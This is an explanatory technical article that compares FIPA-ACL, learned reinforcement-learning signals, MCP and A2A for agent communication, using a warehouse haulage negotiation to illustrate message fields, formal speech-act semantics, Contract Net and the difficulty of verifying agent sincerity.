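# How AI agents communicate: FIPA-ACL, learned signals, MCP and A2A compared

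## What two agents must agree on before they can communicate

In computer science, an agent is a program that observes a situation, decides what to do and acts toward a goal. Agent communication is the exchange of messages between such programs. Some agents follow hand-written rules, some are policies learned through training, and some are systems built on a language model. They may belong to one owner or to several who have never met.

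Engineers have taken three broad approaches to agents' messages. They can fix the meaning of each kind of message in advance, as the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) did in its Agent Communication Language (FIPA-ACL). They can let agents develop their own signals during training, which researchers call emergent communication. Or they can let language models exchange ordinary text and structured data inside a standard wrapper. Two current protocols take this third approach. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects it to other agents.

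### A warehouse with two conversations

We will compare all four using the same warehouse. A buyer agent there needs a pallet moved by 17:00 and can ask three carriers. Carrier A quotes 420 euros, carrier B quotes 390, and carrier C declines. In the same building, a scout, such as a camera running a small program, sees which of two loading docks is open. An approaching truck cannot see the docks, and the scout can send it only one signal.

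The buyer deals over several turns with companies that have their own interests, and the exchange ends with a payment. The scout and the truck have exactly the same goal and need to communicate only one bit.

### Seven things to settle

Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994), in *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, borrowed a division from linguistics. Agents need a common syntax, or at least languages that a program can translate into one another. They need a shared ontology, meaning an agreed vocabulary for the things in their domain. And they need a shared pragmatics: knowing whom to talk to and how to find them, and knowing how to start an exchange and keep it going. Someone who has to build a channel needs a finer division than this, with proof of identity added:

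1. Transport is how the bytes travel. The buyer and carrier B need a connection that both can use, such as HTTP, the protocol of the web. The scout may have only a wire.
2. The envelope is the standardised outer part of a message, with fields such as the sender, the type and an identifier. With three requests outstanding and no identifiers, the buyer cannot tell which of them "390" answers.
3. Content is what the envelope holds, and the two sides need a common form for it. "390", "EUR 390.00" and "three hundred and ninety, if the pallet is wrapped" could all answer the same request.
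4. Meaning covers what the content refers to and what the sender takes on by sending it. 390 could be a binding offer or an estimate, with tax or without.
5. The order of turns is who may send what, and when. The buyer has to know how long to wait for carrier C, and whether silence counts as a refusal.
6. Finding a partner comes before any of the messages. The buyer has to learn that the carriers exist, that they move pallets, and where they accept requests.
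7. Proof of identity is whatever lets the buyer check that a message naming carrier B as its sender really came from carrier B.

Two agents can agree on most of this list and still fail to communicate because they disagree on one item. That item is usually meaning, partly because meaning has two layers. The FIPA-ACL standard fixes in advance only the meaning of the act, so that a receiver can tell a proposal from a question. The symbols inside the message get their meaning from an ontology, which the sender can name in a separate field. FIPA's *ACL Message Structure Specification* (2002) warns that sender and receiver may interpret a referring expression differently. "The north dock" could be one door on the buyer's floor plan and another on the carrier's. Finin and colleagues had already expected many ontologies to develop, one domain at a time, with little prospect of a single shared one.

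*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of three decades of agent research, reports on experiments such as Agentcities, a test network of FIPA platforms. In these experiments, agents that complied with the standard still needed further agreements, made outside the protocol, before they could work together.

Finding a partner also involves choices that affect who handles the traffic. Finin and colleagues described a facilitator, an agent that keeps track of what other agents offer. If the buyer asks it to *recommend* a carrier, the facilitator returns a name and the buyer contacts that carrier directly. If the buyer asks it to *broker* the request, the facilitator forwards the question, collects the answer and passes it back. With *recruit*, the facilitator forwards the question but the carrier replies straight to the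 buyer. According to the tutorial *FIPA Compliant Agents*, FIPA later split the directory into white pages, for looking up an agent by name, and optional yellow pages, called the directory facilitator, for looking one up by the service it provides.

Early designs paid less attention to identity. FIPA's message format has a field for the sender's name but none for evidence that the name is true, and an agent can stay anonymous by leaving its name out. This is tolerable when one company runs every agent on the platform, but it is a poor basis for buying haulage from strangers. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists spoofing, where one agent poses as another, among the risks that grow once agents from different organisations work together.

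### JSON-RPC

MCP and A2A both use a small existing standard called JSON-RPC, though A2A now permits alternatives. RPC stands for remote procedure call: one program asks another to run a named function and return the outcome. JSON is a plain-text format for writing down names with their values. The JSON-RPC Working Group (2010) defined version 2.0, in which a request names a method, supplies its parameters and carries an identifier. If carrier B offered a method called `quote` (an invented name), the buyer's request could look like this:

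```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "method": "quote",
 "params": {"pallets": 1, "deadline": "17:00"}, "id": 7}
```

The response must repeat the identifier, and it must contain either a result or an error, never both:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "result": {"price": 390, "currency": "EUR"}, "id": 7}
```

A request without an identifier is a notification. The receiver must not answer it, so the sender never learns whether the request failed. The working group did not specify a transport, so the same request and response objects can travel over HTTP, through a socket, or between two parts of one program.

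JSON-RPC specifies the message envelope and the simplest possible order of turns, but very little else. For example, carrier C understood the buyer's request and turned the job down. JSON-RPC reserves error codes for calls that go wrong, such as -32601 when the method does not exist and -32602 when the parameters are invalid, but this call did not go wrong. Carrier C's developers could return the refusal as a result with a field marked `declined`, or as an error with a code of their own choosing. JSON-RPC permits both, so the buyer's developers have to find out which one to expect. FIPA-ACL, by contrast, has a performative (the field that states what kind of act a message is) for refusing a request.

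### Language models

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Developers train it on very large amounts of text. It writes by picking one piece, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. To turn the model into an agent, developers add ordinary software that puts incoming messages and descriptions of the available tools into the model's input, then carries out the actions that the model's output calls for.

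This is useful to the buyer because Carrier B can reply "390, if the pallet is wrapped", and a capable model will probably handle the condition even though nobody defined a field for wrapping. Petrova and colleagues call this implicit semantics, because the model infers the meaning from natural language rather than getting it from a shared ontology or formal definition. They argue more broadly that, over thirty years, the work of establishing meaning has moved from the agent platform to annotations on data, and then to the model.

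The drawback is that the agents have no document to check a reading against. If the buyer's model takes "if the pallet is wrapped" to mean that the carrier will do the wrapping, neither side has broken a rule. Another model might read the sentence correctly, and so might the same model on another day, since most systems choose their words with some randomness.

### Reinforcement learning

The scout and the truck can communicate without standards or language. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each step, takes an action, and gets a numerical reward from the environment. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in recent work it is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Under partial observation, an agent sees only part of the situation. Here the scout sees the docks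 but cannot drive, and the truck can drive but does not see the docks, so a signal from the scout is useful.

Suppose both agents receive a reward of 1 when the truck reaches the open dock and 0 when it does not, and each dock is the open one half the time. A truck that ignores the scout averages 0.5. If the scout can send either 0 or 1, the pair can average 1 with either of two codes: 0 for the left dock and 1 for the right, or the reverse. Both codes earn the same reward, so which one the pair adopts depends on chance events early in training.

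The agreement holds only between agents trained together. If a scout from one training run is paired with a truck from another run that arrived at the opposite code, the truck drives to the closed dock every time and averages 0, which is worse than if it had ignored the signal. Nobody designed the code, so engineers have no specification they could check for the mismatch beforehand.

### Who settles what

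In FIPA-ACL, a standards body settles most of the seven items, and the users of the language supply the ontology. With a learned signal, an engineer builds the channel and chooses how many different signals it can carry, and training determines what they mean. In MCP and A2A, the protocol defines the outer parts, and the meaning depends on how the model interprets the text. The table covers each item in turn. In it, an MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent, and an Agent Card is a file in which an A2A agent's operator states what the agent can do and how to reach it.

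| | FIPA-ACL | Learned signal | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | FIPA's transport standards | The engineer who builds the training environment | The MCP specification | The A2A specification |
| Envelope | FIPA's message standard | Usually none | JSON-RPC | JSON-RPC or an alternative that both sides support |
| Content | A formal language that the sender can name | A set of signals that the engineer fixes | Text, and data in a form that each tool prescribes | Text, files or data, as the agents choose |
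| Meaning | FIPA for the act, an ontology for the symbols | The training process | The model that reads the tool's description | The model that reads the message |
| Order of turns | FIPA's interaction protocols | The time steps of the environment | A request, then a response | The states that a delegated task passes through |
| Finding a partner | The directory facilitator | Nobody: the partners train together | The user or developer who connects the server | The Agent Card |
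| Proof of identity | Not in the message; left to the platform | Nobody: the wiring decides who sends | Authorization rules close to common web practice | Requirements in the Agent Card, which its operator can sign |

The entries for MCP and A2A assume that a language model receives the messages, but an operator doesn't have to use one. A carrier could answer A2A requests with a hand-written program and a price list. Its developers would then have decided what the requests mean, in code that the buyer never sees.

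### From KQML to the protocols of 2026

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, is the oldest of the relevant designs. It grew out of a knowledge-sharing programme at ARPA, the American defence research agency, and Finin and colleagues described it in 1994. A KQML message opens with a performative such as `ask-one`, which marks what follows as a request for a single answer. The content can be in any language the two agents share, and the software that carries the message reads the content only to find where it begins and ends.

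FIPA, founded in 1996, built on the same idea and added a formal definition of each act. Its message format and its *Communicative Act Library*, the catalogue of performatives, both became standards in December 2002. FIPA-ACL never spread widely on the open web. Petrova and colleagues attribute this to FIPA agents holding long conversations in which each side had to keep track of the current state, whereas the web favoured simple requests that a server could answer without keeping track of earlier ones.

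Deep emergent communication dates from 2016, when several research groups used reinforcement learning to train neural networks that developed their own signals. The work came from machine learning and owed little to FIPA. The two literatures have stayed so separate that Petrova and colleagues leave multi-agent reinforcement learning out of their history.

The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) dates the announcement of A2A to 9 April 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body, version 1.0 of A2A came out in March 2026 as the first stable specification. MCP's fifth release is named after its date, 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes its main change as a move to a stateless core, in which the protocol no longer relies on the server remembering a session. When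 the Model Context Protocol project (2026) presented the release candidate, it explained that servers which had needed a shared store of sessions could now run behind an ordinary load balancer, which spreads web requests over several machines. MCP had kept session state for its first twenty months, and its developers removed it to fit the same web infrastructure that FIPA's stateful conversations had fitted badly.

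## Writing a FIPA-ACL message and running a negotiation with it

FIPA-ACL is based on an idea from the philosophy of language. In the 1950s J. L. Austin pointed out that people do things by speaking. For example, someone who says "I promise" has made a promise. John Searle, whose *Speech Acts* (1969) is among FIPA's references, separated what an utterance is about from what the speaker does with it. "The pallet leaves by 17:00" can be a report, a promise or an order. FIPA-ACL puts what the message is about in the content field and what the sender does with it in the performative field.

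### Building one message

Suppose the buyer wants carrier B's price for moving a pallet by 17:00. The shortest valid message is `(cfp)`, which stands for "call for proposal", because FIPA requires only one of the 13 fields, the performative. Nobody could answer that message, so the buyer's developers fill in more fields.

`sender` and `receiver` name the agents. When `receiver` holds several names, the sender intends the message for each of them. `reply-to` directs the rest of the conversation to a different agent, for example one in the accounts department.

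The `content` parameter holds the job and the question about its price. Three other parameters describe how to interpret that content: `language` is the formal language it is written in, `encoding` is how the sender encoded it, and `ontology` is the ontology that defines its symbols.

The other five fields are for managing the conversation. `protocol` names the interaction protocol, which defines which messages may follow which. `conversation-id` marks every message in a conversation and must be globally unique. FIPA suggests joining the sender's identifier to a running number. `reply-with` gives a message a label, which the answer repeats in `in-reply-to`. `reply-by` is the latest time the sender would like an answer, by the sender's own clock.

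The buyer's call to carrier B uses ten of the 13 fields. The names and the ontology `haulage` are inventions for this example:

```
(cfp
  :sender (agent-identifier :name buyer@warehouse)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name carrier-b@haulier-b))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name carrier-b@haulier-b)
        (move pallet17 1700))
      (any ?x (= (fee pallet17) ?x)))"
  :language fipa-sl
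  :ontology haulage
  :protocol fipa-contract-net
  :conversation-id buyer@warehouse-42
  :reply-with cfp-b
  :reply-by 20261007T150000000)
```

Developers may leave out a field that the receiver can work out from context, but FIPA defines no mechanism for this and does not guarantee that programs that omit fields will work together. Developers may also add their own fields, with names that begin with `X-`. FIPA attaches no meaning to these. The `protocol` field is optional too, but FIPA warns that doing without an interaction protocol is "an extremely ambitious undertaking". Without one, the agent would have to work out each message it sends, and interpret each one it receives, from the formal meanings of the acts alone.

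### FIPA-SL and the ontology

FIPA-SL, the Semantic Language, is a logical notation written in nested brackets. In the content above, the `action` expression names an agent and a job, which is for carrier B to move pallet 17 by 17:00. The expression that begins with `any ?x` stands for a value x such that the fee for the pallet is x. The buyer uses the two together to ask carrier B what fee it would do the job for. FIPA's formal definition of `cfp` covers only one unknown, so a buyer who wants bids on both price and pick-up time goes beyond it.

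FIPA-SL defines the meaning of `action`, `any`, `=` and connectives such as `and`, but the meanings of `move`, `fee` and `pallet17` depend on the `haulage` ontology, which someone has to write. If the ontology defines `fee` as an amount in euros without tax, the buyer and carrier B both know that 390 excludes tax. If the definition omits tax, they could interpret 390 differently even when their messages are correct FIPA-SL.

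The condition that carrier B might attach to its price, "390, if the pallet is wrapped", would look like this:

```
(and (= (fee pallet17) 390) (wrapped pallet17))
```

A program can now test the condition, but it still cannot determine who is supposed to do the wrapping. To specify this, carrier B needs another symbol, such as `wrapped-by`, which the buyer will understand only if the ontology contains it.

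Developers can use content languages other than FIPA-SL. FIPA's *Content Languages Specifications* (2001) also list KIF (the Knowledge Interchange Format), the web data format RDF, and CCL, a language for describing choices under constraints. Botelho, Willmott and colleagues compared five candidates for the Agentcities project, including FIPA-SL, KIF and the programming language Prolog. The project decided to develop its services in KIF, FIPA-SL or both, so an agent that handled only one would have needed a translator for the other.

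### The 22 performatives

FIPA's *Communicative Act Library* lists its performatives alphabetically. They are easier to take in by use:

| Use | Performatives |
|---|---|
| Giving information | `inform`, `confirm`, `disconfirm`, `inform-if`, `inform-ref` |
| Asking for information | `query-if`, `query-ref`, `subscribe` |
| Asking for an action, or dropping the wish for it | `request`, `request-when`, `request-whenever`, `cancel` |
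| Answering a request | `agree`, `refuse`, `failure` |
| Negotiating | `cfp`, `propose`, `accept-proposal`, `reject-proposal` |
| Communicating through another agent | `proxy`, `propagate` |
| Reporting that a message made no sense | `not-understood` |

A FIPA agent has to support only `not-understood`. If its developers implement any of the others, they must follow FIPA's definition of it.

FIPA treats four of the acts as primitive (`inform`, `request`, `confirm` and `disconfirm`) and builds the rest from them. For example, an `agree` is an `inform` about the sender's own intention. A `query-if` is a `request` for the receiver to perform an `inform-if`, which means telling the sender whether something is true. Agents can plan an `inform-if` or ask another agent for one, but they never send it directly. The receiver sends its answer as an ordinary `inform`.

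### The formal meaning of inform and request

FIPA defines each act by two formulas. The feasibility precondition (FP) has to hold before an agent may perform the act. The rational effect (RE) is the result that the agent hopes to bring about by performing it. When agent i informs agent j that a statement φ is true, the formulas are:

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
  FP:  B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
  RE:  B_j φ
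```

- `B_i φ` means that i believes φ.
- `Bif_j φ` means that j has made up its mind about φ: it believes either φ or the opposite.
- `Uif_j φ` means that j is unsure but leans one way: it thinks either φ or the opposite more likely.
- `¬`, `∧` and `∨` stand for "not", "and" and "or".

So i must believe φ, and i must not believe that j already has a view on φ, whether firm or tentative. The intended result is that j believes φ. When carrier B informs the buyer that the pallet has moved, carrier B must believe that it has. Carrier B does not have to find out what the buyer knows, but it must not send the message if it believes the buyer already has a view on whether the pallet has moved.

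The sender's choice of act also depends on what it believes about the receiver. Suppose the scout could send the truck FIPA messages about the north dock, which is open. If the scout has no reason to think the truck has a view, it uses `inform`. If it believes the truck thinks the dock is probably open, it uses `confirm`. If it believes the truck thinks the dock is closed, it uses `disconfirm` on the statement that the dock is closed. FIPA wrote the preconditions so that these cases would not overlap.

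An `inform` entitles j to conclude that i believes φ and wants j to believe it too, but j is not obliged to believe φ. In FIPA's account, whether j does depends on how far j trusts i to be sincere and reliable. If carrier B tells the buyer that the pallet has moved, the buyer can conclude only that carrier B thinks so, and check a camera.

Even this modest conclusion assumes that carrier B is honest. FIPA concedes in a footnote that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, and places such cases outside the specification. This is a large exclusion for a language meant for negotiation, because carriers competing for a job have reasons to hide information. A carrier that lies about its free trucks violates the precondition of `inform`, but compliance is hard to test because the lie looks the same as an honest message.

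For a request that j perform an action a, the formulas are:

```
<i, request(j, a)>
  FP:  FP(a)[i\j] ∧ B_i Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬B_i I_j Done(a)
  RE:  Done(a)
```

`Agent(j, a)` means that j is the agent that performs a, `Done(a)` means that a has just taken place, and `I_j` means that j intends to bring something about. `FP(a)[i\j]` is the part of a's own preconditions that concerns i's state of mind. The preconditions as a whole say that i meets the conditions a places on it, believes that j is the one to do a, and does not believe that j already intends to do it. The intended result is that a happens. Again, FIPA does not guarantee this result, because j is independent and may have other things to do.

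The term `FP(a)[i\j]` normally adds nothing when the requested action is a physical job, such as moving a pallet, but it matters when the action is itself a message. For example, because of the rule against informing someone who already has a view, the buyer can ask carrier B whether a truck is free only if the buyer has no view yet. On a strict reading of the standard, a buyer who knows the answer cannot ask carrier B the question to test its honesty.

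The standard also gives two versions of the last condition of `request`. In the main definition, i *does not believe* that j already intends the action. In the annex, i *believes that j does not* have the action as a lasting goal. A buyer that knows nothing about carrier B's plans satisfies the main version but not the annex's. The difference affects only agents that compute the conditions, which FIPA does not require. An agent's goals and intentions may be explicit data, or they may be implicit in the assumptions of a simple Java program's author.

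The formulas also constrain brokers. Suppose carrier B uses `proxy` to have a broker inform the buyer that the pallet has moved. In the standard form of `proxy`, the broker must itself meet the preconditions of `inform`, so it must believe that the pallet has moved. A broker that cannot vouch for this can use a weaker form, in which it reports only that carrier B wants to inform the buyer of the move.

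### Nine messages

The buyer's call named `fipa-contract-net` as its protocol. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed the original to let the nodes of a distributed problem solver negotiate over who takes on which task, and demonstrated it on a distributed sensing problem. FIPA (2002) adopted the pattern with small changes, adding rejection and confirmation messages. One agent, the initiator, calls for proposals, and the others, the participants, each propose or refuse. After a deadline, the initiator accepts as many proposals as it likes, possibly none, and rejects the rest.

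Messages 1 to 3 are the calls for proposals. The buyer sends carrier B the `cfp` printed above, and sends carriers A and C copies with the names and the `reply-with` label changed. The messages below use shortened agent identifiers and leave out `language`, `ontology`, `protocol` and `conversation-id`, which stay the same throughout.

Messages 4 and 5 are the proposals from carriers A and B:

```
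(propose :sender carrier-a :receiver (set buyer)
  :in-reply-to cfp-a :reply-with bid-a
  :content "((action carrier-a (move pallet17 1700))
             (= (fee pallet17) 420))")

(propose :sender carrier-b :receiver (set buyer)
  :in-reply-to cfp-b :reply-with bid-b
  :content "((action carrier-b (move pallet17 1700))
             (= (fee pallet17) 390))")
```

Message 6 is carrier C's refusal, with a reason:

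```
(refuse :sender carrier-c :receiver (set buyer)
  :in-reply-to cfp-c
  :content "((action carrier-c (move pallet17 1700))
             (fully-booked carrier-c))")
```

At 15:00 the buyer compares the two bids. Message 7 accepts carrier B's proposal and message 8 rejects carrier A's:

```
(accept-proposal :sender buyer :receiver (set carrier-b)
  :in-reply-to bid-b :reply-with order-b
  :content "((action carrier-b (move pallet17 1700))
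             (= (fee pallet17) 390))")

(reject-proposal :sender buyer :receiver (set carrier-a)
  :in-reply-to bid-a
  :content "((action carrier-a (move pallet17 1700))
             (= (fee pallet17) 420)
             (price-too-high 420))")
```

Carrier B moves the pallet and reports this in message 9:

```
(inform :sender carrier-b :receiver (set buyer)
  :in-reply-to order-b
  :content "((done (action carrier-b (move pallet17 1700))))")
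```

The protocol ends there. Payment would need a conversation of its own.

FIPA's formal definitions show how messages 5 and 7 fit together. With `propose`, carrier B informs the buyer that if the buyer intends carrier B to move the pallet on the stated terms, carrier B will intend to do so. With `accept-proposal`, the buyer informs carrier B that it does intend this. If carrier B meant its proposal and believes the acceptance, it now has to intend to move the pallet on those terms.

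An intention is still weaker than a contract. The binding force comes from FIPA's Contract Net specification, which states that proposals bind the participant and that acceptance commits it to the task. The specification sets no penalty for a carrier that backs out, so if the companies want a penalty, they need a legal agreement outside the protocol.

According to the *Communicative Act Library*, an agent that sends `refuse`, as Carrier C does, asserts that the action is *not feasible* for it. That is true for a fully booked carrier. Read literally, it is false for a carrier that has a free truck but finds the job unprofitable, yet Contract Net gives that carrier no other way to decline a call for proposals. Most developers will simply treat `refuse` as "no".

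### When something goes wrong

Suppose carrier A's program has never heard of the `haulage` ontology. It can send this instead of a bid, with the buyer's original message in place of the dots:

```
(not-understood :sender carrier-a :receiver (set buyer)
  :content "((action buyer (cfp ...))
             (unknown (ontology \"haulage\")))")
```

The buyer learns that carrier A has done nothing in response to the call. It may also learn why, though FIPA does not guarantee that it will understand the reason. In a conversation between two agents, `not-understood` may end the whole protocol and cancel any commitments, but in Contract Net the buyer judges each reply separately, so it can carry on with the other carriers. If carrier B answers the *acceptance* with `not-understood`, FIPA says only that the carrier's commitment "may" be void, so the two companies have to work out whether they still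 have a deal.

The `reply-by` field sets how long the buyer waits for a reply. If carrier C never answers, the buyer stops waiting at 15:00 and chooses among the bids it has. It automatically rejects any later proposal and gives lateness as the reason. The deadline follows the buyer's clock, so a carrier whose clock runs slow can miss it even though its own clock shows a time before 15:00. The deadline applies only to the next message, not to the whole conversation, and the 17:00 limit on the job appears only in the content.

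If carrier B's truck breaks down on the way, carrier B sends the buyer `failure` with a reason. By the formal definition, this message means that the job was feasible when carrier B attempted it, and that carrier B has not done it and no longer intends to. The buyer has already rejected carrier A, so it has to start again with a new call for proposals.

If the buyer changes its mind, it sends `cancel` with the same conversation identifier. Carrier B replies with an `inform` that the interaction is over, or with `failure` if it could not stop. Formally, `cancel` means only that the buyer *no longer intends* the job to happen. If the buyer wants the truck to turn round, it has to send a separate `request` to stop, which carrier B is free to ignore.

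FIPA describes the protocol as a pattern that developers will almost certainly have to elaborate. It explicitly leaves out the effects of cancelling an action and timing problems between agents that act independently. If the buyer sends `cancel` while carrier B's report that the pallet has moved is still in transit, the protocol does not determine who pays.

### The platform and JADE

The buyer still has to find the carriers and get its messages to them. FIPA's *Agent Management Specification* (2001) gave these jobs to an agent platform, which consists of the machines, the supporting software and three services.

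The agent management system (AMS) is the platform's white pages. Each platform has exactly one, and an agent must register with it to get a valid identifier. The identifier contains a permanent name, which can simply be the agent's own name joined to its home platform's, as in `carrier-b@haulier-b`. It can also list the agent's addresses and directories that can supply more. If the buyer knows carrier B's name but not its current address, it sends a search request for the address to one of those directories, typically an AMS.

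The directory facilitator (DF) is a yellow-pages service where the buyer searches for agents that move pallets. DFs can register with one another, so a search that starts in the warehouse's directory can continue in the carriers' directories. The DF does not guarantee that its entries are true, and registering does not oblige an agent to accept work, so Carrier C can advertise haulage and still refuse the job. The 2001 specification makes a DF mandatory on every platform, but the tutorial *FIPA Compliant Agents* treats it as optional.

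The message transport service carries messages between platforms. It puts each ACL message inside another wrapper with its own `to` and `from` fields, and FIPA reserves the word "envelope" for this outer layer. Agents on the same platform may exchange messages by any means.

JADE, a Java framework for writing agents, is the best-known implementation of the FIPA standards. It includes a ready-made DF agent and classes for calling the AMS and the DF, and it represents each message as an `ACLMessage` object. Some developers use the FIPA fields without writing any formal logic. In *Discovery*, a teaching page on JADE's directory, the example provider compares the content of an incoming message with the plain string "ServiceA", which works because the same person wrote both agents.

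JADE itself does not explicitly take the formal semantics of FIPA-ACL into account either, according to the *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide*. The add-on is meant to fill that gap. At its basic level, it checks messages for consistency as an agent sends and receives them. For example, it stops an agent from sending an `inform` whose content is an action, such as "move the pallet", because an agent can only inform another of a statement.

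## Checking that a FIPA-ACL agent follows the standard

Suppose the buyer wants to test whether carrier B's developers have followed FIPA's definition of `inform`, including the part about what the sender believes. At 15:30 it uses `query-if` to ask whether the pallet will arrive by 17:00, and carrier B answers:

```
(inform :sender carrier-b :receiver (set buyer)
  :in-reply-to query-b :protocol fipa-query
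  :conversation-id buyer@warehouse-43
  :language fipa-sl :ontology haulage
  :content "((arrives-by pallet17 1700))")
```

The buyer can use a log of the messages to check whether the message parses and whether it belongs at this point in the conversation, but not whether carrier B has the beliefs that the standard requires.

### What the log settles

Checking the syntax of a FIPA-ACL message is easy. For an `inform` message, a program confirms that the brackets balance, that `inform` is one of the 22 performatives, and that the content is a statement in FIPA-SL. Wooldridge (1999) calls this kind of test trivial in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*.

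A program checks the order of turns by replaying the log against the interaction protocol. FIPA's query protocol lets an agent answer `query-if` with `inform`, so carrier B's message passes. It would have failed if carrier B had sent it in the Contract Net conversation after winning the job, because at that point the buyer is waiting for a report that the job is done or has failed. *Agent Communication*, a set of lecture slides by Chopra and Singh (2012), lists easy compliance checks as a benefit of defining protocols by message order, and gives the main shortcoming of such protocols as their lack of any account of meaning.

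The remaining check is the precondition of `inform`. The buyer's question gives carrier B good reason to think that the buyer has no view yet on whether the pallet will arrive by 17:00, but the log doesn't show whether carrier B believes it will.

Waiting for the outcome does not help much either. If the pallet arrives at 18:00, carrier B may have been honest but hit traffic. If it arrives at 16:50, carrier B may have expected to be late, lied, and been lucky. With a hundred such messages, the buyer could work out how often carrier B's forecasts come true. That rate would help the buyer choose a carrier, but it measures reliability, not compliance with the standard.

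### Reading the program instead

Michael Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, calls a semantics verifiable if someone can decide from an agent's program text whether the agent meets the conditions for the messages it sends. For the remaining check, the buyer would therefore need carrier B's source code. An inspector would then use ordinary program verification, with the definition of `inform` as the specification, to try to prove that the program never sends an `inform` message when the conditions in that definition are false.

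The inspector can't apply FIPA's definitions because nobody has a general method for finding beliefs in a program. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of old software inside a wrapper that translates its output into FIPA messages. Carrier B's agent could be a dispatch program of this kind, with a field that reads `eta = 16:40`. The field might be a careful estimate or a default value that nobody has updated. FIPA has no rule for deciding whether a program with this field "believes" that the pallet will arrive at 16:40.

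A second obstacle is that FIPA-SL is so expressive that no algorithm can decide every question about what follows from a set of its statements. Wooldridge therefore constructed two simpler frameworks, one in propositional logic and one in a logic of knowledge tied to the states of programs. Verification is possible in both, but it is *co-NP-complete*. This means an inspector who has found a violation can demonstrate it quickly, but no known method can always prove quickly that there are none. The time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

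In 1999 Wooldridge designed a small communication language on this basis. An agent's state is its position in its code plus the values of its variables. The agent *knows* a statement if the statement is true in every state of the whole system that looks the same from inside the agent. The rule for `inform` becomes:

```
do_i(inform_i,j(φ)) ⇒ K_i φ
```

The rule to check is that if agent i informs agent j of φ, then i knows φ. For example, a program sets x to 5, adds 1 until x is greater than 6, and then sends the message that x is greater than 6. It sends the message only when x is 7, so it knows that the message is true, and an inspector can prove this from the code.

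Carrier B could pass this test with "my schedule shows 16:40", because the value is in its memory. It would fail with "the pallet will arrive by 17:00", because its memory would be the same even if the truck were about to break down, so it does not know that the pallet will arrive. Wooldridge made the test exact by replacing belief with knowledge, but as a result an agent can no longer use `inform` to make an honest forecast. He offered the language as a proof of concept, not a rival standard.

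Other researchers kept belief in the definitions but limited the kinds of agent they check. Vieira and colleagues work with AgentSpeak, a programming language that stores an agent's beliefs in a database, where an inspector can look them up. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) use model checking, in which software automatically tests whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a specification. Their agents are written in MABLE, a language that also represents beliefs and intentions explicitly. Neither method helps the buyer unless carrier B writes its agent in the required language and hands over the code, and a haulier competing on price has good reason not to.

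### Public meaning, and the case for private meaning

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, also criticised the mental-state definitions in 1998 and concluded that the meaning of a message should be public. *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), a joint statement by nine researchers including Singh, gives the reason. In a system that anyone can join, outsiders cannot see an agent's internal states, so they cannot check compliance with a meaning that depends only on those states.

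*Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025), a paper by proponents of this view, uses football to illustrate public meaning. Saying "foul" makes it a foul and changes the state of the game only if the referee says it, not a player. Nobody has to know what the referee privately believes. Contract Net's rule that proposals are binding is public in the same way.

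Mental-state definitions also fit negotiation badly. Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, links them to AI research on tools that assist people, where cooperation is a reasonable assumption. It is a less safe assumption between two companies closing a deal. The buyer might want to finish with "so the price is 390" just to put it on record, but FIPA's precondition forbids this `inform` because the buyer believes that carrier B already agrees.

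Defenders of mental-state definitions reply that an agent can use them to plan what to say. Vieira and colleagues trace the idea to Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault, who in 1979 described utterances the way planning programs describe physical actions, with conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. Suppose carrier B needs a free dock at 17:00, and the buyer will keep one free only if it believes the pallet is coming. A planner searches for an action whose effect is that the buyer believes this. It finds `inform`, checks the preconditions, and schedules the message before the drive. The planner could not work out what the buyer is likely to believe afterwards from a definition that covers only the sender's public obligations.

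This advantage applies only to agents that plan their messages from scratch. Vieira and colleagues note that such planning takes a great deal of computation, and that many systems use plans prepared in advance. An AgentSpeak agent typically sends a message because a programmer wrote that step into a plan. Carrier B's developers can also use beliefs and intentions inside their own planner even if the standard mentions neither. The planning argument is a good reason to design agents with beliefs and intentions, but the buyer can't use it to check whether an agent follows the standard.

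### Carrier B's promise as a commitment

The main public alternative is the social commitment. Chopra and colleagues define it as a *debtor* committing to a *creditor* to bring about a *consequent* (the promised result) if an *antecedent* (the condition) holds. Singh proposed commitments as the basis for agent communication. According to *G2CP* (2026), Pınar Yolum and Singh then built protocols from them, and Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti used them to define communicative acts.

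FIPA has no performative for promising, so suppose the buyer and carrier B agree to add one called `promise`. Carrier B uses it to say that the pallet will arrive by 17:00 if the buyer's staff wrap it by 16:00. The message creates this commitment:

```
C(carrier-b, buyer,
  wrapped(pallet17, 16:00),
  arrived(pallet17, 17:00))
```

Five kinds of event can then change its status:

| Step | What it means | In the warehouse |
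|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor takes on the commitment | Carrier B sends the promise at 15:30 |
| Detach | The condition comes true, so the debtor now owes the result outright | The buyer's staff wrap the pallet at 15:50 |
| Discharge | The debtor brings about the result | The pallet arrives at 16:50 |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | Carrier B reports a breakdown and pulls out |
| Release | The creditor lets the debtor off | The buyer tells carrier B that tomorrow will do |

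*Semantic Web Technology for Agent Communication Protocols* (2024) treats commitments as facts that messages start and end. It uses the Event Calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold at which times, to reason about them. A program can use the same method to replay a log and list the commitments in force at any moment.

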